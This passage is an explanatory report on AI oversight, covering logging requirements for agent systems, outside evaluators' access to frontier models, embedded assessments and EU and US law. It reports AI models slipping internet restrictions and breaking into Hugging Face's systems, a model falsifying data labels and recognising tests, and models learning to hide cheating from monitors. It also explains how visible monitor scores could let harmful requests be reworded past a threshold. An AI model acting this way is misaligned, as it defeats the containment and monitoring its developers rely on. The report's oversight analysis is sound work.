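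Koch has not tested the method on a working system and relied on public summaries of the international standards. One risk Koch identifies is that turning a broad goal into a precise rule can leave out part of the goal, and this also applies to the helpline. The retrieval requirement helps the editor but not a reader who wants to know why the helpline gave a certain date. The newspaper would need another requirement for that.

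### What automatic checks catch and miss

A team could instead write "log every tool call" in its coding guidelines, but this works only if every programmer and AI agent reads and follows the instruction. Coding agents often ignored such instructions in the pull requests that Ouatiti and colleagues studied. Poor logging also rarely breaks an ordinary build, so nothing alerts the author. Ouatiti and colleagues therefore recommend automatic checks that block code without the required logging. These checks apply even to people who have never seen the guidelines. The researchers did not test whether this improves logs, but the argument is plausible because teams already use the same approach for functional errors.

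OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that develops common formats for software records, describes one tool for this, Weaver, in *Observability by Design*. A team uses Weaver to list the fields that each record should have and mark some as required. During testing, Weaver compares this list with what the software emits and reports any differences. It can also measure how much of the recording code the tests have run and show which fields have changed between two versions of the list. A team can add its own rules, for example that a model version must follow a certain pattern.

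*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) discusses oversight in which people set an agent's rules in advance and inspect its logs afterwards. It distinguishes failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection. A build check is good at catching failures of compliance, such as a missing required field, but it is much less useful if the team specified the wrong fields or nobody reads the log.

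The list of fields is therefore the weak point. Suppose the newspaper requires a field called "tool result", and a programmer fills it with the word "success". The check passes because the log exists and the field isn't empty, but the editor can't see whether the fetched page had the right deadline. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that current agent traces omit key fields, and that existing formats record events without linking each record to a failure it could help detect. The newspaper can instead list the ways the helpline could give a wrong date, work out what evidence would distinguish each cause from the others, and make that evidence a required field.

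*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) provides a list that can help find omissions. It covers user instructions, model outputs, document searches, tool calls, memory operations, observations of the environment, messages between agents and final responses. If the helpline has no long-term memory, the team can mark memory operations "not applicable", so that whoever adds memory later knows to change the entry.

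A check that only counts log statements is even easier to satisfy. Ouatiti and colleagues cite an experiment by Rodriguez and colleagues in which a language model added unnecessary log statements in nearly 83% of cases. Such statements would raise the count but make useful ones harder to find.

Even a complete record may not lead the editor to the cause. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test on logs from groups of AI agents, where the best of three early methods identified the step that caused a failure in only 14.2% of cases. Better models may score much higher, but retrieving a record still doesn't ensure that the editor understands it. The newspaper could test the editor's understanding by planting ten known faults, such as an outdated index or a faulty filter, and requiring the editor to identify at least eight from the records.

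### Making a removal somebody's decision

Recording can conflict with requirements for speed, cost, privacy and security, and it is likely to be dropped if they have automatic tests and it has none. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, includes sample tests that fail when an agent's run costs too much or takes too long. Suppose the helpline has a limit of 3 seconds per answer, and after an update it takes 3.4 seconds, including 0.5 seconds to save the fetched page. A developer could make the speed test pass by deleting the line that saves the page. If the pipeline also tests the record, that deletion fails the second test, and somebody has to choose between meeting the speed limit and keeping the record.

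The choice may be easier than it looks, because the helpline could save the page in the background after sending the answer, though it would lose the record if the program crashed first. Text also takes up little storage, so cost is a weak argument against keeping it.

To protect privacy, the specification should set a separate retention period for each field. For security, it should also limit who can read the record. Someone who could see a misuse monitor's scores, for instance, could keep rewording a harmful request until its score fell below the threshold. Investigators need those scores, but the people who send the requests should not see them.

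When the newspaper does decide to give something up, it can record the decision as a waiver, a signed exception to a requirement:

| Entry | Illustrative waiver |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Retrieval of flagged answers, version 3 |
| Exception | Save the address and digital fingerprint of each fetched page, but not its text |
| Reason | Answers take 3.4 seconds, and the limit is 3 |
| Alternative considered | Saving in the background, which needs two weeks' work |
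| What the newspaper loses | If a page changes, the editor can't tell whether the page was wrong or the model misread it |
| Person affected | The corrections editor, who objects |
| Approved by | The managing editor |
| Expires | After 30 days |

The pipeline can read the waiver and allow the release until the expiry date, after which the check fails again. Without an expiry date, a temporary exception could easily become permanent. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a broader record that links technical decisions to their owners, approvals and waivers, and makes later tampering detectable.

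In *The Missing Layer*, Kumar and Jha (2026) argue that organisations need a shared way to write specifications for AI oversight, so that one document drives the checks during use, the tests and the alerts to staff. Two of their six principles are that domain experts should be able to write the specifications themselves and that specifications from different teams should work together. They also want every specification to have an owner and a process for changing it. In their example of an AI system that advises on drug doses, a clinical safety committee owns the specification, the medical director and the head of information security must approve each new version, and the hospital keeps the audit records for seven years.

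A decision can be traced only if its record identifies the version of the specification in force and the organisation has kept that version, along with the name of whoever was responsible for it. The helpline therefore has to store the requirement's version number with every answer and keep old requirements and waivers for at least as long as the answers' records.

Kumar and Jha are building a prototype for agents that load company data into databases, but they have published no measured results. Their claim that the field lacks such specifications rests on their own reading of existing systems, and they have left a structured survey for later. However, the parts the newspaper needs are ordinary engineering practice and don't depend on a shared standard. A manager could still approve every waiver without reading it. But if someone later finds a wrong deadline, the editor can find out why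 the page's text is missing, who agreed to stop saving it and what they knew about the consequences.

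## How outside evaluators can keep access after release

A provider may let an outside evaluator read a model's raw chain of thought for a few days before launch, but this access usually ends at launch unless a contract extends it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators work inside their companies for days, weeks or months. Some of these arrangements cover released models, but the company involved chooses which models and can keep some of the evidence out of the published report.

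The argument that evaluators need to do more than send prompts and read answers goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues presented at a conference in June 2024. An auditor limited to prompts can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so backdoors are hard to find. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which this auditor has to guess. An auditor with access to gradients can search for the trigger, since gradients show which changes to the input push the model towards the hidden behaviour. Casper and colleagues also argued that a company can give this access without handing over the model, if it combines technical, legal and physical safeguards.

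### Model, information and time

Casper also helped develop the taxonomy of evaluator access that Charnock and colleagues published in January 2026. The taxonomy separates access to the model, information about the model and time for testing, because a company can be generous with one and strict with another.

Outside evaluators can be given access to the model, ranging from black-box to white-box, and information about its training data, how the company has set it up for use, the company's own test results and its safeguards. Companies can disclose a lot or very little about each of these subjects. If a model fails to answer a question about growing a dangerous virus, an evaluator who hasn't seen its standing instructions can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been instructed to refuse. OpenAI once told METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, that METR's findings did not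 contradict the company's internal results. That is some reassurance, but METR could not check the statement without seeing those results.

How much evaluators can do with their access depends on how much time they have. In three weeks or less, they can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, far more than the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

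Charnock and colleagues combine these aspects into three access levels:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Prompts and answers, raw chain of thought, versions saved during training, a version without refusal training, filters that the evaluator can switch off | Token probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' responses, further training on the evaluator's own data | All activations and gradients, further training towards any goal the evaluator sets |
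| **Information** | Standing instructions, topics in the training data, how the safeguards work and perform, brief statements about internal results | Tool settings, how the company ran its own tests | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| **Time** | At least 20 working days | No more | More than 20 working days |
| **What an evaluator can find** | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Rarer behaviour, and safeguards that fail under pressure | Abilities the model hides, and signs of deception in its activations |
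| **Suggested use** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models that are much more capable than the last | Models whose release depends on the result |

Token probabilities show how much testing the step from AL1 to AL2 can save. Suppose a model that nearly always refuses a dangerous request would begin its answer with "Sure" once in 10,000 runs. If *p* is the probability of this in one run, the chance that an evaluator misses it in *n* runs is

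(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the probability of "Sure" is 0.0001, a black-box evaluator needs about 30,000 runs to reduce the chance of never seeing it to 5%. An evaluator with access to token probabilities can read that probability from a single run. This works best when the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, the probability of "Sure" depends on that reasoning, so the evaluator has to average over many chains of thought.

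More access of one kind can't fully make up for a lack of another. A full internal report is of little use to an evaluator who has only a week, and an evaluator could read the entire training dataset and still miss a backdoor that white-box tests would find.

Charnock and colleagues based the levels on public reports and conversations with experts, so companies may privately grant more access than the scheme describes as normal. They judged that frontier companies could clearly provide AL2. As of January, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

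The taxonomy covers tests before release, and its time limit is measured in days of testing. Someone who wants to examine a model after release also needs to know how long the company will keep that exact version available. Charnock and colleagues argue for such stable access, partly because a company that controls the only working copy can publish only its best runs.

### Parity with the company's own testers

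A fixed list of access rights goes out of date when companies invent new testing tools. To avoid this problem, Apollo Research and AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, proposed a rule called access parity in May 2026. If a company's own testers relied on some form of access, its outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent. The company could refuse only by showing that the access is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well, so evaluators wouldn't have to prove in advance that a request will produce a finding.

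In an experiment on Mythos Preview, Anthropic weakened the internal direction that represents being tested. Under the parity rule, for example, Anthropic would let outside evaluators do the same through a setting on a private API. An evaluator would send a scenario, choose how strongly to weaken the direction, and read what the model did. The weights, the activations and the direction could all stay on Anthropic's servers.

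Parity with a company's internal testers gives an outside evaluator little if the company does little testing, and a company could even stop using a diagnostic tool to avoid sharing it. Apollo Research and AVERI partly address this by also asking for a fixed minimum: access to the raw chain of thought, activations, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, and the relevant tools, plus the ability to train the model further.

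### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company, usually in its offices, with almost the same access as an employee. Interest in embedding evaluators grew after OpenAI's models got around restrictions on internet access during an internal test in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have caught this incident, which happened much earlier in development. Such a test also examines only the model, while the damage depended on how well OpenAI contained and monitored it.

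Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (October 2026) sets out four claims a developer should be able to make about its models. All four concern subversion, which here means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align and control it or its successors. The right-hand column lists material that could test each claim.

| Claim | What an evaluator could examine |
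|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, reward signals and versions saved during training |
| Strong tests do not bring out subversion | The models, with enough computing power for new tests |
| The model never attempted subversion in the company's own use | Records of internal use and warnings from monitors |
| Somebody would detect the reasoning behind an attempt | Raw chains of thought and the monitoring system |

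The third claim is the hardest to establish. One bad transcript disproves it, but a search that finds none supports it only to the extent that the company kept its logs and the evaluator knew what to look for. A search can easily have gaps, as when Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a whole batch of transcripts.

The first claim requires what Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, in which the evaluator follows the later stages of training and checks how the developer responded to warning signs. It is reassuring if a model cheated on a task halfway through and the company fixed the task. But if the company trained the model until a monitor stopped flagging the cheating, the model may have learned to hide it, and only the intermediate versions and training records could reveal this.

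*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous embedded assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. Evaluators would keep their access at launch, so they could follow a model from training into use and check whether the company's corrections worked. The company would have to give them whatever they asked for or tell them its specific reason for refusing. If a serious concern remained unresolved, they could take it to the company's board or another oversight body.

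### Grading the audit and licensing the auditor

AI Assurance Levels are a proposed scale, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit deserves. They would let a reader distinguish a three-day test from a year-long audit when both conclude "we found no evidence of serious risk". At AAL-1 the auditors examine a system for a limited time, while at AAL-4 they verify it continuously, with methods that would hold up even if somebody tried to deceive them. Charnock and colleagues' access levels instead describe what access the evaluator received. Good access doesn't guarantee a good audit, because the auditors can still ask the wrong questions.

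Another proposal, promoted by the US nonprofit Fathom, is for governments to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI developers. A developer that passed would get some protection in lawsuits, which would give it a reason to open its systems. The organisation would answer to the government for its licence, so it could insist on access without fearing that one offended company would put it out of business. But if developers can choose among organisations, they may go to the least demanding one, and the arrangement then depends on the government being willing to withdraw licences.

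### What companies have granted

Evaluators have had access to unreleased models for some time. For example, OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outsiders secure access to early versions of GPT-5. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on raw chains of thought from several developers' models.

Evaluators can still get very little time before a launch. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, well below the 20 working days of AL1. It could see the chain of thought on two of those three days. The model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of samples. Given this and the short time, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

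Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe the first embedded assessment, which took place in March 2026. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

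In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outsiders "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first four partners on 16 November: Apollo, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. The table lists these agreements alongside the earlier ones.

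| Evaluator and company | Time | What it could or will examine | Released models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, OpenAI | Three days in 2026 | Near-final GPT-6 Astra | No, a version from before launch |
| METR, Anthropic | Three weeks in March 2026 | Part of the monitoring of internal agents | No, it tested the monitors |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI | Six days in July and August 2026 | Agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident | No, internal models |
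| Transluce, OpenAI | Six weeks from early December 2026 | Raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many old transcripts | Yes, and at least one internal model |
| Apollo, OpenAI | Four months, announced in November 2026 | Models, training data, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Yes, selected ones, and unreleased models |
| METR, OpenAI | Announced in November 2026 | Versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The agreement covers a training run, not a product |

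Only the Transluce agreement and Apollo's four-month agreement clearly extend to models that customers can already use. They let outside evaluators re-examine a released model and see its raw reasoning, which customers can't see. But both agreements end on a fixed timetable, and neither gives evaluators a standing right to investigate new faults that customers report.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can bring some of their own tools and ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides on each request and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information from the report. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models, so if it found that an internal model deceived people more than the released ones, the public would not learn this from the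 report. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version, which would include the finding.

Goodfire has the role closest to white-box access. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish what it learns, so the public may benefit. The arrangement is some evidence that outsiders can work on a closed model's internals, but weaker evidence that they can audit them independently.

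Critics pointed out that the contracts fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, Apollo's terms require the evaluators to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx objected that employees tell evaluators what they are missing, and that a company can't provide this through a list of documents. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

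Evaluators with access may also be unable to publish their evidence. METR saw internal data at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The conclusion was still published, and NPR reported that it had caused concern in the field, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the reasoning behind it.

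### Running a test without taking the model away

Evaluators can work with a model's internals without receiving a copy of them. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access, and a test under it could run as follows:

1. The company and the evaluator agree on the model version, the tests, the dates and the kinds of result that may leave.
2. The company loads that version on its own machines and gives the evaluator a temporary account that can do only what the tests require.
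3. The evaluator sends an instruction, for example to run 1,000 prompts, apply a probe to one layer and return the scores.
4. The company's machines run the model and the probe, then delete the activations.
5. The system logs everything the evaluator did, and a filter or a person checks that only the agreed results leave.
6. The account closes by itself on the agreed date.

This protects the weights because they are far larger than the output. If the 1,000 prompts contain a million tokens, one layer's activations for the illustrative model with 70 billion weights come to about 16 GB, but the 1,000 scores that leave take up only 4 KB. The weights take up 140 GB, so even a dishonest evaluator who could smuggle out 1 MB a day would need more than 380 years to copy them. A size limit doesn't protect secrets short enough to state in a sentence, such as an unusual training method, so the company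 has to rely on output checks and confidentiality agreements for those.

Some experiments require the evaluator to change the model's activations during a run, so the interface has to accept those instructions as well as return a score. The company also has to decide whether evaluators may run their own code on its machines or only choose from a menu of experiments. A menu is safer, but it limits evaluators to experiments the company has thought of.

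This arrangement protects the company better than it protects the evaluator. The company's engineers can read the test prompts and could use them to train the next model to pass. The evaluator also has to trust that the company loaded the right version of the model.

A secure enclave reduces both problems. It is a protected area of a chip that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read it. Before anyone sends anything secret, the chip produces a signed fingerprint of the program it is about to run. The company and the evaluator each compare this fingerprint with that of the program they agreed on. If the two match, the company sends the model's weights and the evaluator sends the test questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can decrypt them. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the result.

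The program can also compute a fingerprint of the weights, which a later auditor could use to confirm that two tests examined the same model. The fingerprint would not show that customers receive that model unless the company served them from hardware that produced the same proof.

Enclaves are not yet ready for routine audits of the largest models. Charnock and colleagues note that the version Trask and colleagues described in 2024 requires all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient at large computations. *eDIF*, the European trial of remote research on open-weight models, is a prototype of the simpler arrangement, in which a researcher sends an experiment to somebody else's machines. Sending back only scores would avoid most of the long download waits its users reported. But the trial shows little about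 secrecy, because anyone could already download the models it used.

For now, companies rely more on physical control. Transluce's staff work on OpenAI's premises, using devices and a workspace that OpenAI provides. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that on-site work allows more sensitive access than a remote connection, because the company can supervise it and restrict what leaves the building.

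### Leaks and staff time

Companies' main objection to deeper access is the risk of leaks. An evaluator who tests a safety filter learns how to get past it, and a criminal who obtained the evaluator's notes could do the same. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its staff could unintentionally carry useful know-how from one to the other. Embedded evaluators may also overhear things unrelated to their assignment.

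Charnock, Williams and colleagues respond by proposing measures used in other industries, including background checks, separate rooms, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power plants, banks and meat plants. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, because evaluators will still remember useful ideas they have seen. The risk also varies greatly with what evaluators request. Raw reasoning from a few hundred test runs reveals much less than the training code, so the objection is a better reason to match the safeguards to the material than to refuse access to both.

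Companies may also worry that an evaluator will uncover something embarrassing or unlawful. Agreeing on publication rules in advance can help protect confidential details, but a company can't reasonably expect a guarantee that an audit will find nothing unpleasant. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would allow redactions of sensitive information, but not of findings that are merely unfavourable.

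Giving outside evaluators access also takes staff time. Engineers have to prepare the environment, security staff have to supervise it, and the people who understand the systems best tend to be the busiest. Standard contracts and a single contact person would save some of this work. In the first METR assessment, one evaluator found weaknesses in three weeks that Anthropic's own staff had missed, which suggests that the company benefits too. A continuous programme with several organisations would take far more time, and a small provider could struggle to staff it.

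### Dependence on the company's goodwill

The company chooses which evaluators to invite, so it has influence over them even if it never interferes with a report. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. An evaluator in this position knows that a harsh report could make the next agreement harder to get.

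Evaluators have tried to limit this influence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to use several evaluators who keep editorial control. It also says companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them or make any payment depend on the findings. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

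An evaluator's right to describe the limits of its own work may matter as much as the money. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar agreement. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

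Some evidence suggests that evaluators use their independence. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and it did not treat GPT-6 Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as good news. These are weak tests of independence, since an evaluator can decline to reassure the public without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the assessments may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

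Publishing a refusal puts pressure on a company, but it doesn't give the evaluator the missing records. Evaluators can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, both part of the organisation they are assessing. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would eventually let evaluators take the most serious unresolved concerns to a government body. Many inspectors in banking and meat production have a legal right to enter, which none of these evaluators has.

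The companies also choose what evaluators study. OpenAI's first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they are unlikely to explain why a released chatbot gives voters a wrong deadline. The nonprofit that counted such errors before the midterms can repeat its test on the public products, but it would need a provider's invitation to find out what caused the errors.

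## What the law requires on logs and model access

European regulators can order AI companies to provide access to their systems, and from December 2027 EU law will require some companies to keep logs. EU law does not expressly give customers a right to read a model's reasoning. Laws on frontier models in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

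### Logs for high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because of its use, for instance in recruitment, credit scoring or policing. The newspaper's voter helpline would probably not count as high-risk even in Europe. The Act's list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but the helpline only tells readers how and when to register.

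Under the Act, the "provider" of a system is the company that puts it on the market under its own name. That company, which we call the system provider, has often bought the model inside the system from another company, which we call the model provider.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system's performance after release and monitor its operation. The article specifies what to log only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

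Providers of other systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant. A recruitment system that logged each application and its score, but not the full prompt, might comply. The article does not mention reasoning text, token probabilities or activations.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with recent changes marked, contains most of the related duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers' duties.

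| Who | Duty | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| System provider | Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | The system's lifetime |
| System provider | Keep the logs it controls (Article 19) and open them to an authority that makes a reasoned request (Article 21) | At least six months |
| System provider | Keep technical documentation for the authorities (Article 18) | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
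| System provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use (Article 72) | The system's lifetime |
| Deployer | Keep the logs it controls (Article 26) | At least six months |
| Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if it may present a risk (Article 26) | As long as it uses the system |

Logs must be kept for at least six months, though data protection law can shorten that period. Six months would have been too short for the January break-in by a Claude model.

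Both duties to keep logs cover only logs "under their control". When a system runs on a closed model, the raw reasoning is on the model provider's servers, and the model provider has no duty under Article 19 unless it also provides the high-risk system. The law therefore may not require anyone to keep the reasoning. A deployer that receives the reasoning as an encrypted block controls the block, but it is unclear whether text the deployer can't read counts as a log.

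Article 14 requires system providers to make human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, overrule it and stop it. The article mentions the interpretation tools "available" but doesn't require anyone to supply a particular tool. Article 13 also requires instructions that cover the system's accuracy, known risks and oversight measures and, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

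### Later starting dates

Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A recruitment system launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. But if it runs on a closed model, the model provider will eventually retire that version, and the system provider will have to switch to another model. The regulation does not settle whether switching models counts as a significant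 change in design.

Article 72, on monitoring after release, has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because the postponement covers a different chapter of the Act. But the rules that define a high-risk system have not started to apply, so the article probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which leaves companies three months to use them.

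### What European regulators can demand

The AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, has stronger rights of access than any customer. With some exceptions, it supervises systems whose provider also developed the model, such as a chatbot run by the company that trained its model. It also supervises AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

Under the Digital Omnibus, the AI Office can order these companies to give it access to their systems and explain them. It can enter their premises in the EU, copy records and appoint independent experts and auditors to help. A company that resists an investigation risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

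The AI Office can also order a company to retain data and documents. Such an order could stop a company from deleting raw reasoning during an investigation, but it can't recover reasoning already deleted. The regulation does not specify whether "access" to a system includes its activations. A company could dispute such an order before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission has separate powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting information and access to models. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission evaluate a model through an API or other technical means, and appoint independent experts to do so, who do not need an invitation from the company.

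### The Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most detailed European text on evaluators' access. It applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the EU AI Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in this category. Companies can sign the Code or show in another way that they meet the Act's requirements.

Appendix 3.4 requires signatories to give their evaluation teams adequate access, which includes activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought "as appropriate". The teams should also get the version of the model with the fewest safety measures, relevant training data, earlier test results, and enough time, computing power and engineering help. Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to give independent external evaluators adequate access on the same basis, although Apollo Research describes this as a standard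 for in-house evaluators.

The phrase "as appropriate" leaves signatories some room to refuse. The Code defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose", which here is assessing or reducing systemic risk. Signatories must also minimise the chance that a model deceives its evaluators. If a model often recognises tests, an evaluator can argue that activations are necessary because prompts and answers are no longer enough. The company can reply that the raw chain of thought is sufficient, or that deeper access would endanger the model's security, which the Code directs it to consider. Apollo Research wants official guidelines on what access counts as state of the art, which would leave less to each company's judgement.

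A company doesn't need external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed the process. The second is when an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, fails to find a qualified evaluator. In that case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

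Under Measure 3.5, access continues after release but is narrower. Signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains of thought if available, and a version with the fewest safety measures. The same exception for similarly safe models applies. The measure does not list activations or gradients. The company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so no particular organisation has a right to access. As the Code defines it, post-market monitoring ends when the company retires the model, although someone might discover a serious fault later.

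The Code also requires signatories to investigate serious incidents. A company that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach must send the AI Office a first report within five days and an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The final report is due within 60 days after that and must include a root cause analysis covering the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed. The company must keep the documentation for at least five years.

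A company can't do this analysis well without a record of the run, so signatories have a reason to keep one. But the Code requires them to report only "to the best of their knowledge", and the five-year retention period applies to information gathered about an incident. The incident rules don't require a company to save every run in case something goes wrong.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 is the oldest of the three state laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) summarises New York's duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

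| Law | In effect from | Main duties | Access to internals for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. Report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework. Report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. | Not required |
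| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, and an annual independent audit from 2028. | Depends on what the audit covers |

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but not what those evaluators could see. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If a developer redacts a published document, it must keep the redacted information for five years.

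The incidents that companies must report in California include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must be reported only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer would often need the model's raw reasoning or a detailed trace to notice such deception, but the law doesn't require the company to keep these records.

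Illinois comes closer to requiring access, because an auditor needs evidence to examine. An auditor could use documents and interviews to check whether a company followed its own safety framework, but checking whether the company's claims about a model are true would require testing the model and, for some claims, examining its reasoning or activations.

### Federal proposals

Congress had not passed any of the main federal proposals by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

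The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would do the most for access because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Unlike the evaluators now working at OpenAI, they would not need the company's invitation. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This could encourage companies to keep records that would help their defense, or to delete records that a claimant could use. Most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028.

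Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator could refuse to approve a model it could not examine properly, but it would have less leverage once the model was on sale. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but not binding federal safety standards.

Anthropic has circulated a bill of its own. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and that the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part.

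The government could also set conditions as a customer. Apollo Research suggests putting access standards into the evaluations that agencies use when they buy frontier AI for high-stakes work, under the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act. This would affect only companies that want government contracts.

### A recruiter who sees only a score and a summary

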